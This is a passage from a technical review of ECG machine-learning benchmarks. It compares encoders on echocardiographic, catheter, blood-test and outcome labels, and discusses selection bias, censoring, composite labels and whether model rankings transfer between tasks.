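Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that waveform labels carry information about structural disease. They started with ST-MEM and trained it on PTB-XL to estimate the probability of each of the 71 report statements. Then they ran it on the EchoNext-Mini ECGs and used the 71 probabilities to predict the composite label.

Their final model is a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

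log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + weighted sum of the seven clinical variables + f₁(r₁) + f₂(r₂) + … + f₇₁(r₇₁)

Here p is the probability of structural heart disease, r₁ is the probability of the first statement, and f₁ is a smooth curve that the model learns for that statement. Because each f is a curve and not a fixed weight, a rise from 5% to 20% in the probability of atrial fibrillation can have a larger or smaller effect on the prediction than a rise from 70% to 85%. A doctor can plot each curve to see how the finding affects the prediction. The curves for atrial fibrillation, hypertrophy, inferior infarction and non-diagnostic T-wave changes tend to rise, so a higher probability of the finding goes with a higher risk of structural disease.

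| Model | Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | seven clinical variables | 0.748 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | the same, plus 71 statement probabilities | 0.808 | 0.769 |
| Additive model | the same, plus 71 statement probabilities | 0.828 | 0.797 |
| EchoNext-Mini baseline | seven clinical variables and the raw signal | 0.820 | 0.789 |

With 30% of the training data, the additive model reached 0.821, about the same as the baseline model did with all of it.

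A model given only an ECG's likely PTB-XL statements and a few simple variables can match a network trained directly on echocardiograms, which is a strong point in favour of the standard benchmarks. Its lead of 0.008 does not show that it performs better, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily and Zhou and colleagues report no paired test.

Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion, however. Zhou and colleagues never tested the 71 probabilities without the clinical variables, which reach 0.748 alone. The probabilities also contain more information than a cardiologist's statements. A cardiologist either writes "left ventricular hypertrophy" or doesn't, while ST-MEM may give one patient 12% and another 31% because of details in the signal that no report mentions. The probabilities therefore work much like an embedding, and a model that received only the cardiologists'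 yes-or-no statements would probably do worse.

### Six encoders on structural disease

Berger and colleagues repeated their linear-probe experiment on EchoNext-Mini and on a private set of pressure measurements. The table gives the AUROCs for probes trained on all the training labels.

| Encoder | Any structural disease | Ejection fraction 45% or less | Leaking tricuspid valve | High wedge pressure | High lung artery pressure |
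|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| CLOCS | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| HeartLang | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| D-BETA | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| KED | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MERL | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

On the composite, the untrained encoder ties with MERL, the best pretrained encoder, and comes within 0.01 of the baseline model that used the patient's age and sex. Averaged over all the EchoNext labels, the untrained encoder scores 0.773 and MERL 0.791. With 1% of the training labels, it has the highest average (0.694), though its lead over MERL, KED and D-BETA is within the noise.

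The pretrained encoders do only slightly better than the untrained one on low ejection fraction, and a likely reason is that much of the available signal is easy to extract. Abbaoui and colleagues describe a model for low ejection fraction whose most important inputs were bundle branch blocks, atrial fibrillation and conduction disorders, and the untrained encoder already detects bundle branch blocks very well. Sampling noise can't explain the small difference, because the test set has more than 900 positive cases.

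Scores on the composite may also be close to the highest that any model can reach from the ECG. The baseline model, the additive model, the untrained encoder and MERL use very different methods, yet all four score between 0.81 and 0.83. The full EchoNext model trained on more than ten times as many ECGs and reached 0.85, though it was tested on different patients. If the ECG contains little more information about the composite, even a much better encoder could not score much higher.

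MERL does have an advantage on some single findings. Its AUPRC for low ejection fraction was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the untrained encoder, and its AUROC for a leaking tricuspid valve was 0.04 higher. Neither advantage shows up in the composite. A separate question is whether an encoder's rank on rhythm labels predicts its rank on findings like these.

### Pressures measured by catheter

The two pressure columns come from right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube through a vein into the right side of the heart and then into the lung arteries. When the tip blocks a small artery, the pressure measured beyond it, called the wedge pressure, approximates the pressure in the left atrium. It rises when the left side of the heart cannot clear the blood arriving from the lungs, and a high value can explain why a patient is breathless. Wedge pressure is clinically meaningful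 because doctors use it to guide treatment.

Berger and colleagues had 9,226 ECGs with catheter pressure measurements, from 5,072 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. All the encoders scored between 0.68 and 0.74 for wedge pressure, and only HeartLang was significantly worse than MERL. Scores for average pressure in the lung arteries ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. The 95% intervals for wedge pressure are about 0.06 wide, so a test set several times larger might show differences between encoders that now look equal.

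The AUPRCs for lung artery pressure are high, from 0.84 to 0.89, although the AUROCs are modest, which is only possible if most of the patients had high pressure. Doctors seldom catheterise healthy hearts, so an ECG model has to separate patients with high pressure from others who were ill enough to need the procedure. The data are private, so other groups cannot rerun the test.

### Blood tests as labels

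Blood tests are an easy source of labels because hospitals run many of them and store the results as numbers. Some of the substances these tests measure also directly affect the ECG. Potassium, for example, controls how heart cells recover after each beat, and too much of it can stop the heart. Shaulian and colleagues describe a 2019 model, trained on more than 1.5 million ECGs, that detected high potassium from two leads with AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.883.

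Lunelli and colleagues made blood tests one of the ten tasks in BenchECG. A model has to predict whether each of several test results is normal or abnormal. They kept only the markers that earlier work had predicted from ECGs with an AUROC above 0.7. This prevents the benchmark from filling up with tests the ECG cannot reveal, but it also excludes markers that only a better encoder than those in the earlier work could detect.

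In *ECG-LabWAS* (November 2026), Liu, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned ECGFounder to predict the results of 50 blood tests from a single ECG lead, which is what a bedside monitor or a watch records. Counting high and low results separately gave 89 possible abnormalities. They trained the model on emergency patients at Stanford and then applied it unchanged to 115,921 patients in MIMIC-IV. They shortlisted the 33 abnormalities that had enough cases and that the model detected with an AUROC above 0.60 at both hospitals.

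| Abnormality | AUROC at Stanford | AUROC in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| High NT-proBNP (released by an overstretched heart) | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| High troponin (released by damaged heart muscle) | 0.769 | 0.740 |
| High creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| Low potassium | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| High potassium | 0.715 | 0.637 |

Only eight of the 33 scored above 0.7 at both hospitals, so a strict version of the BenchECG rule would remove most of the list.

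KED and D-BETA score about 0.9 on the infarction label in PTB-XL, which records what a reader saw on the trace. High troponin is much harder to predict than this label. The comparison isn't exact, since the PTB-XL infarcts are mostly old, the Liu model uses one lead, and troponin also rises in other illnesses. Even so, a score of 0.9 on the PTB-XL label shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how well a model would catch a heart attack in an emergency department.

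Liu and colleagues also found that the model had mostly not learned to detect the 33 abnormalities separately. One shared component, which they interpret as general severity of illness, accounted for 59% of the variation in its 33 scores. For 14 of the abnormalities, the score for a different abnormality predicted the result better than the abnormality's own score did. For example, the score for low albumin, a blood protein that carries much of the calcium, predicted low calcium better than the low-calcium score did. The scores for low potassium, NT-proBNP and creatinine did carry information specific to those tests. An encoder's average performance over many blood tests may therefore mostly measure how well it recognises sick people.

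### Only patients who had the test have a label

A clinician can label any ECG by reading it, but a label from an echocardiogram exists only if a doctor ordered the scan. In the South Korean study, *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, one hospital had ECGs from 259,943 adults, of whom only 59,433 (23%) also had an echocardiogram. Shaulian and colleagues warn that studies built from patients who had the scan may not show how a model would perform in people who were not selected for imaging.

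The patients in EchoNext-Mini are not typical. In the test set, 43% have structural heart disease, and about three quarters of the ECGs come from emergency departments or hospital wards. By contrast, the US study PREVUE-VALVE screened people aged 65 to 85 in pharmacies and found moderate or severe valve disease in 8.2%.

The ECG itself can also influence who gets the test. A doctor who sees a left bundle branch block may well order an echocardiogram, while a patient with a weak heart and an ordinary-looking trace may never have one. The dataset would then contain too many cases that are easy to detect from an ECG and too few of the hidden ones, where a model would be most useful, and models would look better than they are. However, the patients without disease in EchoNext-Mini had some reason to visit a cardiologist, so they are probably harder to tell apart from the sick than healthy people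 would be, which would make models look worse. Nobody can tell from the dataset which effect is larger.

The same problem affects blood tests. In MIMIC-IV, nearly every patient in the Liu study had a sodium result, but only 3,150 had a result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and half of those were high. Liu and colleagues set their cut-off using patients whose doctors had ordered the test. With that cut-off, the model flagged about 60% of all admissions as having high C-reactive protein. They left untested patients out when scoring the model on each test, whereas the EchoNext rule counts a missing entry in a report as normal.

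To remove the bias, researchers would have to give the test to everyone in a group, as the PREVUE-VALVE team did. More data of the same kind would not remove it, because doctors would have referred the extra patients for the test too.

### Uncertain measurements and sharp cut-offs

An echocardiogram shows the heart's structure better than an ECG does, but its results still depend on who makes the measurements. Elias and Finer list differences between observers as a source of error in their labels. Suppose one examiner measures a patient's ejection fraction as 44% and another as 47%. Both are reasonable readings of the same heart, but one makes the patient a positive case and the other a negative one.

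A cut-off makes small errors like this one matter and hides large differences. Ejection fractions of 46% and 65% both count as normal, while 44% and 15% both count as abnormal. If a model gives a patient at 46% a high score, this counts as an error in the AUROC, but some such errors turn out to be early warnings. Abbaoui and colleagues report that in a study of narrowed aortic valves, patients with a false alarm from the ECG model were about twice as likely to develop the disease over the next 15 years as those whom the model had classed as disease-free.

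EchoNext-Mini includes the measurements themselves, so benchmark designers could avoid part of this problem by leaving out patients close to the cut-off, reporting scores at more than one threshold, or checking how well a model ranks patients by ejection fraction. Elias and Finer already define severe versions of four findings, such as an ejection fraction of 35% or less and a wall thickness of 1.6 cm or more.

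Two of the eleven labels, high pressure in the lung arteries and a fast tricuspid leak, measure almost the same thing. Doctors estimate the pressure from the speed of the leak. The pressure difference across the valve, in mmHg, is about four times the square of the speed in metres per second, so the 3.2 m/s cut-off corresponds to a difference of 41 mmHg. Adding a few mmHg for the pressure in the right atrium gives roughly 45 mmHg, the cut-off for the pressure label. Yet 12.8% of the test patients are positive for pressure and only 6.9% for speed. High pressure in the right atrium could explain some of this difference, as could reports that gave the pressure but left out the speed, because a missing speed would count as negative. Whatever the cause, a macro-average over the eleven labels counts pressure in the lungs twice.

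### One label for many conditions

The composite label suits a model that helps doctors decide whom to refer for an echocardiogram. Zhou and colleagues note that a patient with a high score would be referred whichever of the eleven findings was responsible, so the model doesn't need to name the disease. Combining the findings also makes positive cases more common, which raises the positive predictive value.

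The composite label is less satisfactory for comparing models. It counts a heart wall 1.3 cm thick and a severely narrowed aortic valve equally, though the valve may need replacing and the wall may need only blood pressure control. Thick walls are also the most common finding, present in 46% of the positive patients in the test set, and the baseline model detects them worst. Only 12% of the positive patients have a narrowed aortic valve, so a model could become much better at finding narrowed valves and barely improve its composite score.

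Composites with the same name also differ from one study to the next. Abbaoui and colleagues describe four.

| Model | Ejection fraction | Heart muscle | Valve disease | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rECHOmmend | 50% or less | wall between the ventricles over 1.5 cm | moderate or severe | 0.91 |
| EchoNext | 45% or less | wall 1.3 cm or more | moderate or severe | 0.85 |
| PRESENT-SHD | below 40% | severe hypertrophy | moderate or severe, left side only | 0.89 |
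| ADAPT-HEART | below 40% | severe hypertrophy | moderate or severe, left side only | 0.88 |

EchoNext's definition of disease also includes a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries and fluid around the heart. Its AUROC is the lowest in the table, below even that of ADAPT-HEART, which uses one lead instead of twelve. EchoNext isn't necessarily the weakest model, because it has to find milder thickening and more kinds of disease, and each team tested its model on its own patients. Researchers who use EchoNext-Mini can compare their models directly because they all use the same patients and the same definition. Their results still apply only to that definition, so a clinic that wants to find narrowed aortic valves should look at the score for that specific label.

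## Labels taken from what happens later: heart failure, death and hospital diagnoses

A forecasting label records what happened to a patient in the months or years after the ECG, and researchers usually get this from old hospital records. These labels are harder to build than any others in the field, whereas an echocardiogram from the same week can label an ECG almost at once. But death and emergency admission matter to patients far more directly than a heart wall 1.3 cm thick, which is a strong argument for including forecasts in ECG benchmarks, as Berger and colleagues want.

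### Choosing the start, the horizon and the event

A forecast starts from one recording, the index ECG, and covers a fixed period, the horizon. Researchers then need a rule for what counts as an event within that period. For heart failure, the rules differ a lot:

- Berger and colleagues count an ejection fraction below 40% on an echocardiogram within one year of the ECG.
- The team behind *Heart failure risk stratification using artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram images* (2025) followed people in the US, the UK and Brazil until their first hospital admission for heart failure.
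- For *Electrocardiogram-based artificial intelligence to predict incident heart failure risk*, researchers searched ten years of hospital records with a language-processing model that had matched the accuracy of a committee of clinicians.
- Graf, Riedemann and colleagues, in *Prediction of Systolic Heart Failure from Real-World ECG Data*, used routine diagnosis codes, because echocardiograms are hard to obtain for very large collections.

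These rules pick out different patients, because heart failure doesn't always weaken the heart's pumping. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) describes a common form in which the ejection fraction is 50% or more. If a hospital admits a breathless patient with an ejection fraction of 55%, that patient is a positive case in a study that counts admissions and a negative one under Berger and colleagues' rule. The labels would be reversed for someone with an ejection fraction of 35% and no symptoms.

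Ill people have more ECGs than healthy people, so if every recording is used as the index ECG for a separate forecast, a fairly small number of very ill patients can supply much of the test set.

### Patients who leave follow-up or die of something else

Suppose a label records whether a patient dies within five years, and one patient moves to another city after two. The researchers don't know whether that patient died in the remaining three years, a problem statisticians call censoring. Counting the patient as a survivor may be wrong, and dropping the patient discards two years of good information.

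Patients who die of another cause can no longer develop heart failure. If researchers label a patient who died of cancer in the second month "no heart failure", a low score counts as correct even though the patient was extremely ill. Researchers can instead censor the patient at death, which assumes that the patient would otherwise have had the same risk as similar survivors, or count death and heart failure together as one event. Each choice gives a different benchmark. Forecasts of death from any cause avoid this problem, which is one advantage.

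The usual way to train a model on censored data is the Cox partial likelihood, which Lunelli and colleagues use for the mortality task in BenchECG. For patient i the model outputs a number φᵢ. The quantity e^φᵢ is the patient's hazard ratio, the risk of dying at any given moment relative to a reference patient. The training loss is:

loss = − Σᵢ δᵢ [ φᵢ − ln Σⱼ e^φⱼ ]

Here δᵢ is 1 if patient i died during follow-up and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum runs over everyone still in follow-up when patient i died. The BenchECG paper omits the minus sign, but training by minimisation needs it.

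| Patient | What happened | Hazard ratio from the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | died after 1 year | 2 |
| B | moved away after 2 years, alive | 4 |
| C | died after 4 years | 1 |

When A died, all three were in follow-up. According to the model, the chance that A would be the one to die at that moment was 2 / (2 + 4 + 1), or 0.29. When C died, nobody else was left, so C's death adds nothing to the loss, which is −ln(2/7), or 1.25. If training swapped the ratios of A and B, the chance would rise to 4/7 and the loss would fall to 0.56. B's two years of follow-up helped to train the model even though the data record no death for B.

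The concordance index handles B in a similar way. It uses only pairs in which the records show who died first. The pair A and B counts because B was alive when A died, and A and C also counts. B and C does not, because B might have died before or after C. The model correctly ranks A above C but wrongly ranks B above A, so its concordance is one out of two, or 0.5. After the swap it would be 1.

The loss and the concordance both assume that people who leave follow-up have the same later risk as people with the same score who stay. This assumption fails if the sickest patients go home to die and disappear from the records. Both also depend only on relative risk, so doubling every patient's predicted hazard ratio changes neither. A model with good concordance may therefore still be unable to estimate a patient's chance of dying within five years.

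### One-year heart failure at Massachusetts General Hospital

Berger and colleagues tested forecasting on a private collection from Massachusetts General Hospital, with 913,420 ECGs from 82,244 patients. They removed ECGs without the data needed for this task, leaving 426,081 ECGs from 46,694 patients. They split the data by patient and fitted linear probes to the same six encoders as before.

| Encoder | AUROC | AUPRC |
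|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| KED | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| D-BETA | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| HeartLang | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Untrained | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| CLOCS | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.29. Pretraining on text reports raised AUROC by 0.05, about as much as KED gained on PTB-XL SUPER and more than any encoder gained on the EchoNext composite. The confidence intervals here are at most about 0.01 wide, but they are probably too narrow because some patients have more than one ECG.

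More than half of the ECGs were excluded before the experiment began. The label depends on an echocardiogram in the following year, so the excluded patients probably include many who stayed well and never needed one, and some who died before having one. The forecast applies to people whose doctors later ordered an echocardiogram, and nobody knows on the day of the ECG who those people will be.

### Whether the label means new disease

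Berger and colleagues describe the endpoint as the development of heart failure within a year, but 29% of the ECGs in the group they used are positive, which suggests that it is something else. *Electrocardiogram-based artificial intelligence to predict incident heart failure risk* reports heart failure over ten years in only 578 of 16,351 people (3.5%) in its test set from Massachusetts General Hospital. The definitions differ, but a gap that large must mean that the patients were very different.

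The dataset comes from *Forecasting left ventricular systolic dysfunction in heart failure with artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Bergamaschi, Yau and colleagues built a model called PULSE-HF for patients who already have heart failure. The model estimates the chance that a patient's ejection fraction will be below 40% during the year after the ECG. A patient whose ejection fraction is 30% on the day of the ECG and 32% six months later counts as a positive case without any new disease. Berger and colleagues do not describe removing such patients.

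Suppose that, in an invented group of 100 patients, 24 have an ejection fraction below 40% on the day of the ECG, and 20 of those 24 still do a year later. Of the other 76 patients, ten fall below 40% during the year. A model that detects today's low ejection fraction perfectly, but has no information about the future, would reach an AUROC of 0.80 at predicting the later result. So a score of 0.83 on the real task could come mostly from detecting ejection fractions that are already low.

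PULSE-HF partly allows for this, because it takes the patient's earlier ejection fractions as input along with the ECG. The encoders in the experiment by Berger and colleagues had only the ECG. In *Can AI help predict which heart-failure patients will worsen within a year?*, Yau told MIT IMES that PULSE-HF differs from other methods because "instead of detection, it does forecasting". The cleanest way to check this on the benchmark would be to score separately the patients whose last known ejection fraction was 40% or higher, since any success in that group would be a real forecast.

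The endpoint can still be clinically meaningful. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that ejection fraction changes over time and that a fall is linked to more illness and death. If doctors knew which patients were likely to get worse, they could see those patients sooner and others less often. The endpoint, a low ejection fraction in the coming year among people under cardiac care, is useful to predict but differs from new heart failure.

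Studies of new heart failure have to exclude people who already have it. This is hard to do from hospital records because a patient's first visit to a hospital may come years after another hospital made the diagnosis. Researchers can address this with a blanking period. They use the year after a patient's first recorded visit only to identify existing disease, and start forecasting after that.

Even then, detection and forecasting are hard to separate. *Heart failure risk stratification using artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram images* took a model designed to detect a weak left ventricle at the time of the ECG and tested whether it predicted later admissions. This makes biological sense, since a heart that is already slightly weak is more likely to fail. But a model may score well on such a forecast by detecting disease that an echocardiogram would have found on the day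 of the ECG.

### Death in Brazil and in Boston

The mortality task in BenchECG uses only public data, so other groups can repeat it. Lunelli and colleagues fine-tuned each model on CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection of 345,779 ECGs that records how long each person was followed and whether they died. They then tested the models unchanged on the Boston hospital patients in MIMIC-IV. Five-year mortality is 4.7% in the Brazilian data and 36% in the Boston data.

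| Model | Concordance in Brazil | Concordance in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.827 | 0.706 |
| ECGFounder | 0.822 | 0.688 |
| xECG | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| Transformer pretrained like xECG | 0.785 | 0.701 |
| ST-MEM | 0.774 | 0.694 |
| xECG architecture without pretraining | 0.650 | 0.630 |

Every model scored lower in Boston than in Brazil. The Brazilian scores are slightly inflated, because they come from the validation data that Lunelli and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model. Differences between the patients probably account for most of the drop. The Brazilian data cover a general population that includes teenagers and people in their nineties, so a model can get many pairs right by ranking older patients above younger ones. In the Boston hospital, where more than a third of patients die within five years, it has to rank sick people against one another.

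Pretraining made a larger difference here than on the standard benchmarks. It raised xECG's concordance in Boston by 0.080 and its AUROC on PTB-XL by 0.037. The five pretrained models differ from each other by at most 0.022.

To test whether xECG's forecast added information beyond age and sex, Lunelli and colleagues sorted the Boston data by the model's risk score and compared the top and bottom quarters with the middle half. After adjustment for age and sex, the hazard ratio for death was 2.10 in the top quarter and 0.389 in the bottom quarter. A person in the top quarter was about twice as likely to die at any given time as someone of the same age and sex in the middle half. This is good evidence that the ECG holds information about survival that age and sex do not, but the analysis did not adjust for illnesses the doctors already knew about.

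The reported precision of those ratios is doubtful. The 95% interval for the top quarter runs from 2.09 to 2.12, and an interval that narrow would require well over 100,000 deaths. The study had 161,352 patients and a five-year mortality of 36%, so there can't have been that many. The analysis probably treated each ECG as a separate patient.

The record of deaths may also be incomplete. Lunelli and colleagues took it from the MIMIC file of hospital admissions, which gives the time of deaths in hospital. If they relied on that file alone, they would have counted patients who died at home after discharge as survivors.

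### Hospital diagnoses, deterioration and intensive care

Researchers can easily take many other outcome labels from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, and Al-Masud and colleagues include several in their benchmark. In one group of tasks, a model has to predict the discharge diagnosis codes from the first ECG of an emergency department visit, with separate tasks for heart disease and for all other diagnoses. In another group, it has to predict deterioration, admission to intensive care, and death within several time limits.

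The table lists the AUROCs of S4, the small network that did very well on PTB-XL without pretraining, alongside the best earlier results that Al-Masud and colleagues cite.

| Task | S4 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diagnoses at discharge | 0.908 | 0.843 |
| Other diagnoses at discharge | 0.849 | 0.764 |
| Deterioration | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.747 | 0.746 |
| Death | 0.874 | 0.816 |

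Al-Masud and colleagues trained one model on all these tasks together and attribute the improvements to this. If they are right, learning to identify patients' diagnoses also helps a model predict who will deteriorate. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that an ECG model's predictions for dozens of blood tests mostly shared one component, general severity of illness. No foundation model did significantly better than S4 on deterioration, intensive care or death.

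Admission to intensive care has the lowest score and shows no improvement over earlier work. It depends partly on doctors' decisions, which take into account how many beds are free and whether the patient wants aggressive treatment, and an ECG shows neither. Death is the least ambiguous event on the list, but its score of 0.874 can't be compared with the 0.710 in BenchECG. S4 was trained on patients from the same hospital as the test patients, and the two results use different time limits and measures.

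Staff assign discharge codes days after the ECG, but the codes often describe conditions that were already present. For example, a woman comes to the emergency department with a broken hip. She has had diabetes for 20 years, her first ECG shows atrial fibrillation, and she catches pneumonia on the ward. Her discharge record may list all four conditions. The diabetes and the broken hip came before the ECG, a doctor diagnosed the atrial fibrillation from the same ECG that the model receives, and only the pneumonia developed later. An average score over such codes mixes all of these, and the atrial fibrillation code is another form of the waveform label.

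Discharge codes are also imperfect evidence of disease. Hospitals use them largely for billing, and Karabayir and Akbilgic warn that hospital records contain wrong codes and miss undiagnosed conditions. A missing code therefore doesn't show that a patient is healthy. The advantage of codes is that they are plentiful. Graf and colleagues could use them to train on the Harvard-Emory database, which has more than ten million ECGs, and few hospitals have echocardiograms on that scale. To forecast new diagnoses, researchers could also keep only codes that first appear in a later stay, though this would leave fewer positive cases.

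### How much of a forecast comes from age and known illness

The risk of heart failure and death rises steeply with age, and models can estimate age from an ECG. In BenchECG's age task, the five fine-tuned models estimated the Boston patients' ages with average errors between 8.2 and 9.9 years. A model can therefore predict death fairly well by estimating age, which doctors can already find in the patient's chart.

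A hospital would want to know how much the ECG adds to what it already has on file, so the baseline should be a simple model that uses the patient's age, sex and known illnesses, not an untrained encoder. For the heart failure patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, the most important input to such a model would probably be the last measured ejection fraction. Berger and colleagues report no such baseline.

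Karabayir and Akbilgic compare a network that receives only the ECG with two standard clinical risk scores, reporting each one's AUROC for predicting heart failure within ten years. The Framingham score uses age, weight, blood pressure, diabetes and a few other factors, and the ARIC score uses a similar list that includes smoking. The ECG network and the ARIC score were both developed with data from the same US study, ARIC.

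| Population | Developed heart failure | ECG only | Framingham score | ARIC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIC, a US study of middle-aged adults | 6% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MESA, a US study with more ethnic groups | 4% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hospital records from Memphis | 26% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

In the first two groups, the ECG does about as well as the clinical formulas, and the confidence intervals overlap. This is impressive for a ten-second recording, but a doctor who already has the patient's blood pressure and medical history has little reason to switch. The results from these groups are also the most trustworthy, because ARIC and MESA recorded ECGs as part of the study rather than because a doctor was worried.

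The ECG model clearly outperforms the risk scores only in the Memphis records. Karabayir and Akbilgic take this as a sign that ECG models transfer better between populations. They also suggest another explanation, that the risk scores depend on recorded diagnoses, some of which are wrong or missing. Both may be true. If the second is, the ECG model's advantage comes from not relying on those diagnoses, and it would shrink in a clinic that takes a careful history.

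A newer model, ECG2HF, did somewhat better. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Analysis to Predict Incident Heart Failure* compares it with a 15-item clinical score, also over ten years. At two Boston hospitals, ECG2HF's AUROC was 0.061 higher than the score's (95% interval 0.025 to 0.097). At Beth Israel Deaconess it was 0.038 higher (95% interval −0.010 to 0.086), so the true difference there could be zero.

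The ECG2HF team also reports net reclassification, which measures whether patients move into the right risk group when one model replaces another. The groups were ten-year risks below 10%, from 10% to 20%, and 20% or more. Net reclassification is the share of future cases that move up minus the share that move down, plus the share of everyone else that moves down minus the share that moves up. It was 0.16 at the first two hospitals and 0.23 at Beth Israel Deaconess, where the gain in AUROC was less certain. One possible reason for the higher value there is that better calibration can also improve net reclassification. If the clinical score put too many healthy people above 20%, a model could fix that without ranking anyone better.

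To find out whether a doctor should use both an ECG model and a risk score, researchers would add the ECG to the score and measure any improvement. Comparing the model with the score doesn't answer that question.

### Can an unpredictable event make a good benchmark?

Whether a patient develops heart failure next year depends partly on later events, such as an infarct or a decision to stop taking medication, that no model can detect in today's ECG. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, and critics argue that it makes such endpoints unsuitable for benchmarks.

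Even a perfect model, one that gives every patient's exact risk, can have a low AUROC. Suppose half of all patients have a true one-year risk of 10% and the other half have a risk of 40%. Of every 100 patients, 25 have the event, five from the low-risk half and 20 from the high-risk half. The perfect model's AUROC is 0.70, which a leaderboard reader who expects scores above 0.9 would think was poor.

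Berger and colleagues defend such endpoints by pointing to other machine-learning benchmarks that drove progress without near-perfect scores. The comparison is not quite fair, because a careful person could correct the wrong labels in a typical image benchmark, whereas an ECG may not contain the information needed to forecast the outcome. They also cite Northcutt and colleagues, who argue that label errors destabilise benchmarks, which hardly supports their case.

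Experiments support using later outcomes as benchmark labels. A benchmark needs a gap between models that is large compared with the noise, and the distance from a perfect score matters much less. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) trained two models on more than a million ECGs, one of them pretrained on unlabelled data. On data from the researchers' own hospital, the two were almost identical at recognising 77 heart conditions, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.992. The gap was larger for predicting atrial fibrillation within five years, where the pretrained model scored 0.742 and the other 0.734. Both scores are modest, but the difference was significant because the test had 132,050 ECGs.

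When an ECG contains little information about a later outcome, models differ only slightly in how well they predict it, and detecting those differences takes a very large test set. Few public datasets with outcomes are large enough. Even if a difference of 0.008 is real, it may not matter to any patient.

A stronger version of the objection, which Berger and colleagues don't discuss, is that nobody knows the highest possible score for a real endpoint. If scores for one-year heart failure stall at 0.83, researchers can't tell from the benchmark whether the models are weak or the ECG doesn't contain enough information to do better. Better care after the ECG can also lower a good model's score, because the model loses points for rating a patient as high risk if a doctor recognises the danger and treats the patient in time to prevent the event.

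## Whether rankings on waveform labels carry over to disease and outcomes

Labels from echocardiograms and follow-up records take a lot of work to build. Researchers could skip them if the encoders that read waveforms best were also best at detecting structural disease and predicting outcomes. Several groups have tested encoders on both kinds of endpoint. Encoders that score low on the standard benchmarks usually also score low on disease and outcomes, but the top-ranked encoders often don't keep their place.

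### Six encoders on three datasets

Berger and colleagues scored the same six encoders on waveform and echocardiographic labels, so the two rankings can be compared directly. The table gives the macro-AUROC of probes trained on all the labels, with each encoder's rank in brackets.

| Encoder | PTB-XL SUPER | CSN | EchoNext-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.901 (2) | 0.862 (3) | 0.791 (1) |
| D-BETA | 0.893 (3) | 0.947 (1) | 0.774 (2) |
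| Untrained | 0.861 (4) | 0.763 (6) | 0.773 (3) |
| KED | 0.909 (1) | 0.910 (2) | 0.766 (4) |
| HeartLang | 0.824 (5) | 0.791 (5) | 0.736 (5) |
| CLOCS | 0.821 (6) | 0.809 (4) | 0.714 (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n encoders, and d as the difference between an encoder's two ranks, the formula is:

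ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The six encoders' rankings on SUPER and EchoNext-Mini have a Spearman correlation of 0.66. KED falls from first on SUPER to fourth on EchoNext-Mini, below the untrained encoder. MERL, D-BETA and the untrained encoder each move up one place, and the other two keep their ranks. The correlation between the CSN and EchoNext-Mini rankings is lower, at 0.37.

Six encoders are too few to prove much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.66 or more would still occur by chance 9% of the time (63 of 720 possible orders), and one of 0.37 or more would occur 25% of the time (179 orders). D-BETA leads the untrained encoder on EchoNext-Mini by only 0.001, and if those two swapped places, the correlation with CSN would drop from 0.37 to 0.09. The untrained encoder also scored unusually low on CSN. Replacing its score with the average of the 18 untrained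 ResNets (0.82) would raise the correlation from 0.37 to 0.66.

Across the six encoders, performance on SUPER has a correlation of 0.93 with performance on forecasting heart failure within a year, which is unlikely to arise by chance even with so few encoders. Ranking the encoders on SUPER would have been a good guide to how well they forecast heart failure, but only a mediocre one for the echocardiographic labels.

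### Eight foundation models on 26 tasks

Al-Masud and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of eight foundation models, using 12 public datasets and 26 tasks that together cover 1,650 targets. They sorted the tasks into seven categories: reading adult ECGs, reading children's ECGs, heart structure, heart diagnoses at discharge, other diagnoses at discharge, acute care, and patient characteristics. As baselines, they also trained two networks from scratch, S4 and Net1D, the latter being the architecture ECGFounder uses.

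The table gives some of the macro-AUROCs after fine-tuning.

| Model | PTB-XL SUPER | CPSC2018 | EchoNext-Mini | Heart diagnoses | Other diagnoses | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.701 | 0.810 |
| ECG-CPC | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.831 | 0.781 | 0.719 | 0.803 |
| MERL | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.712 | 0.800 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.921 | 0.974 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
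| ECG-FM | 0.916 | 0.972 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.719 | 0.811 |
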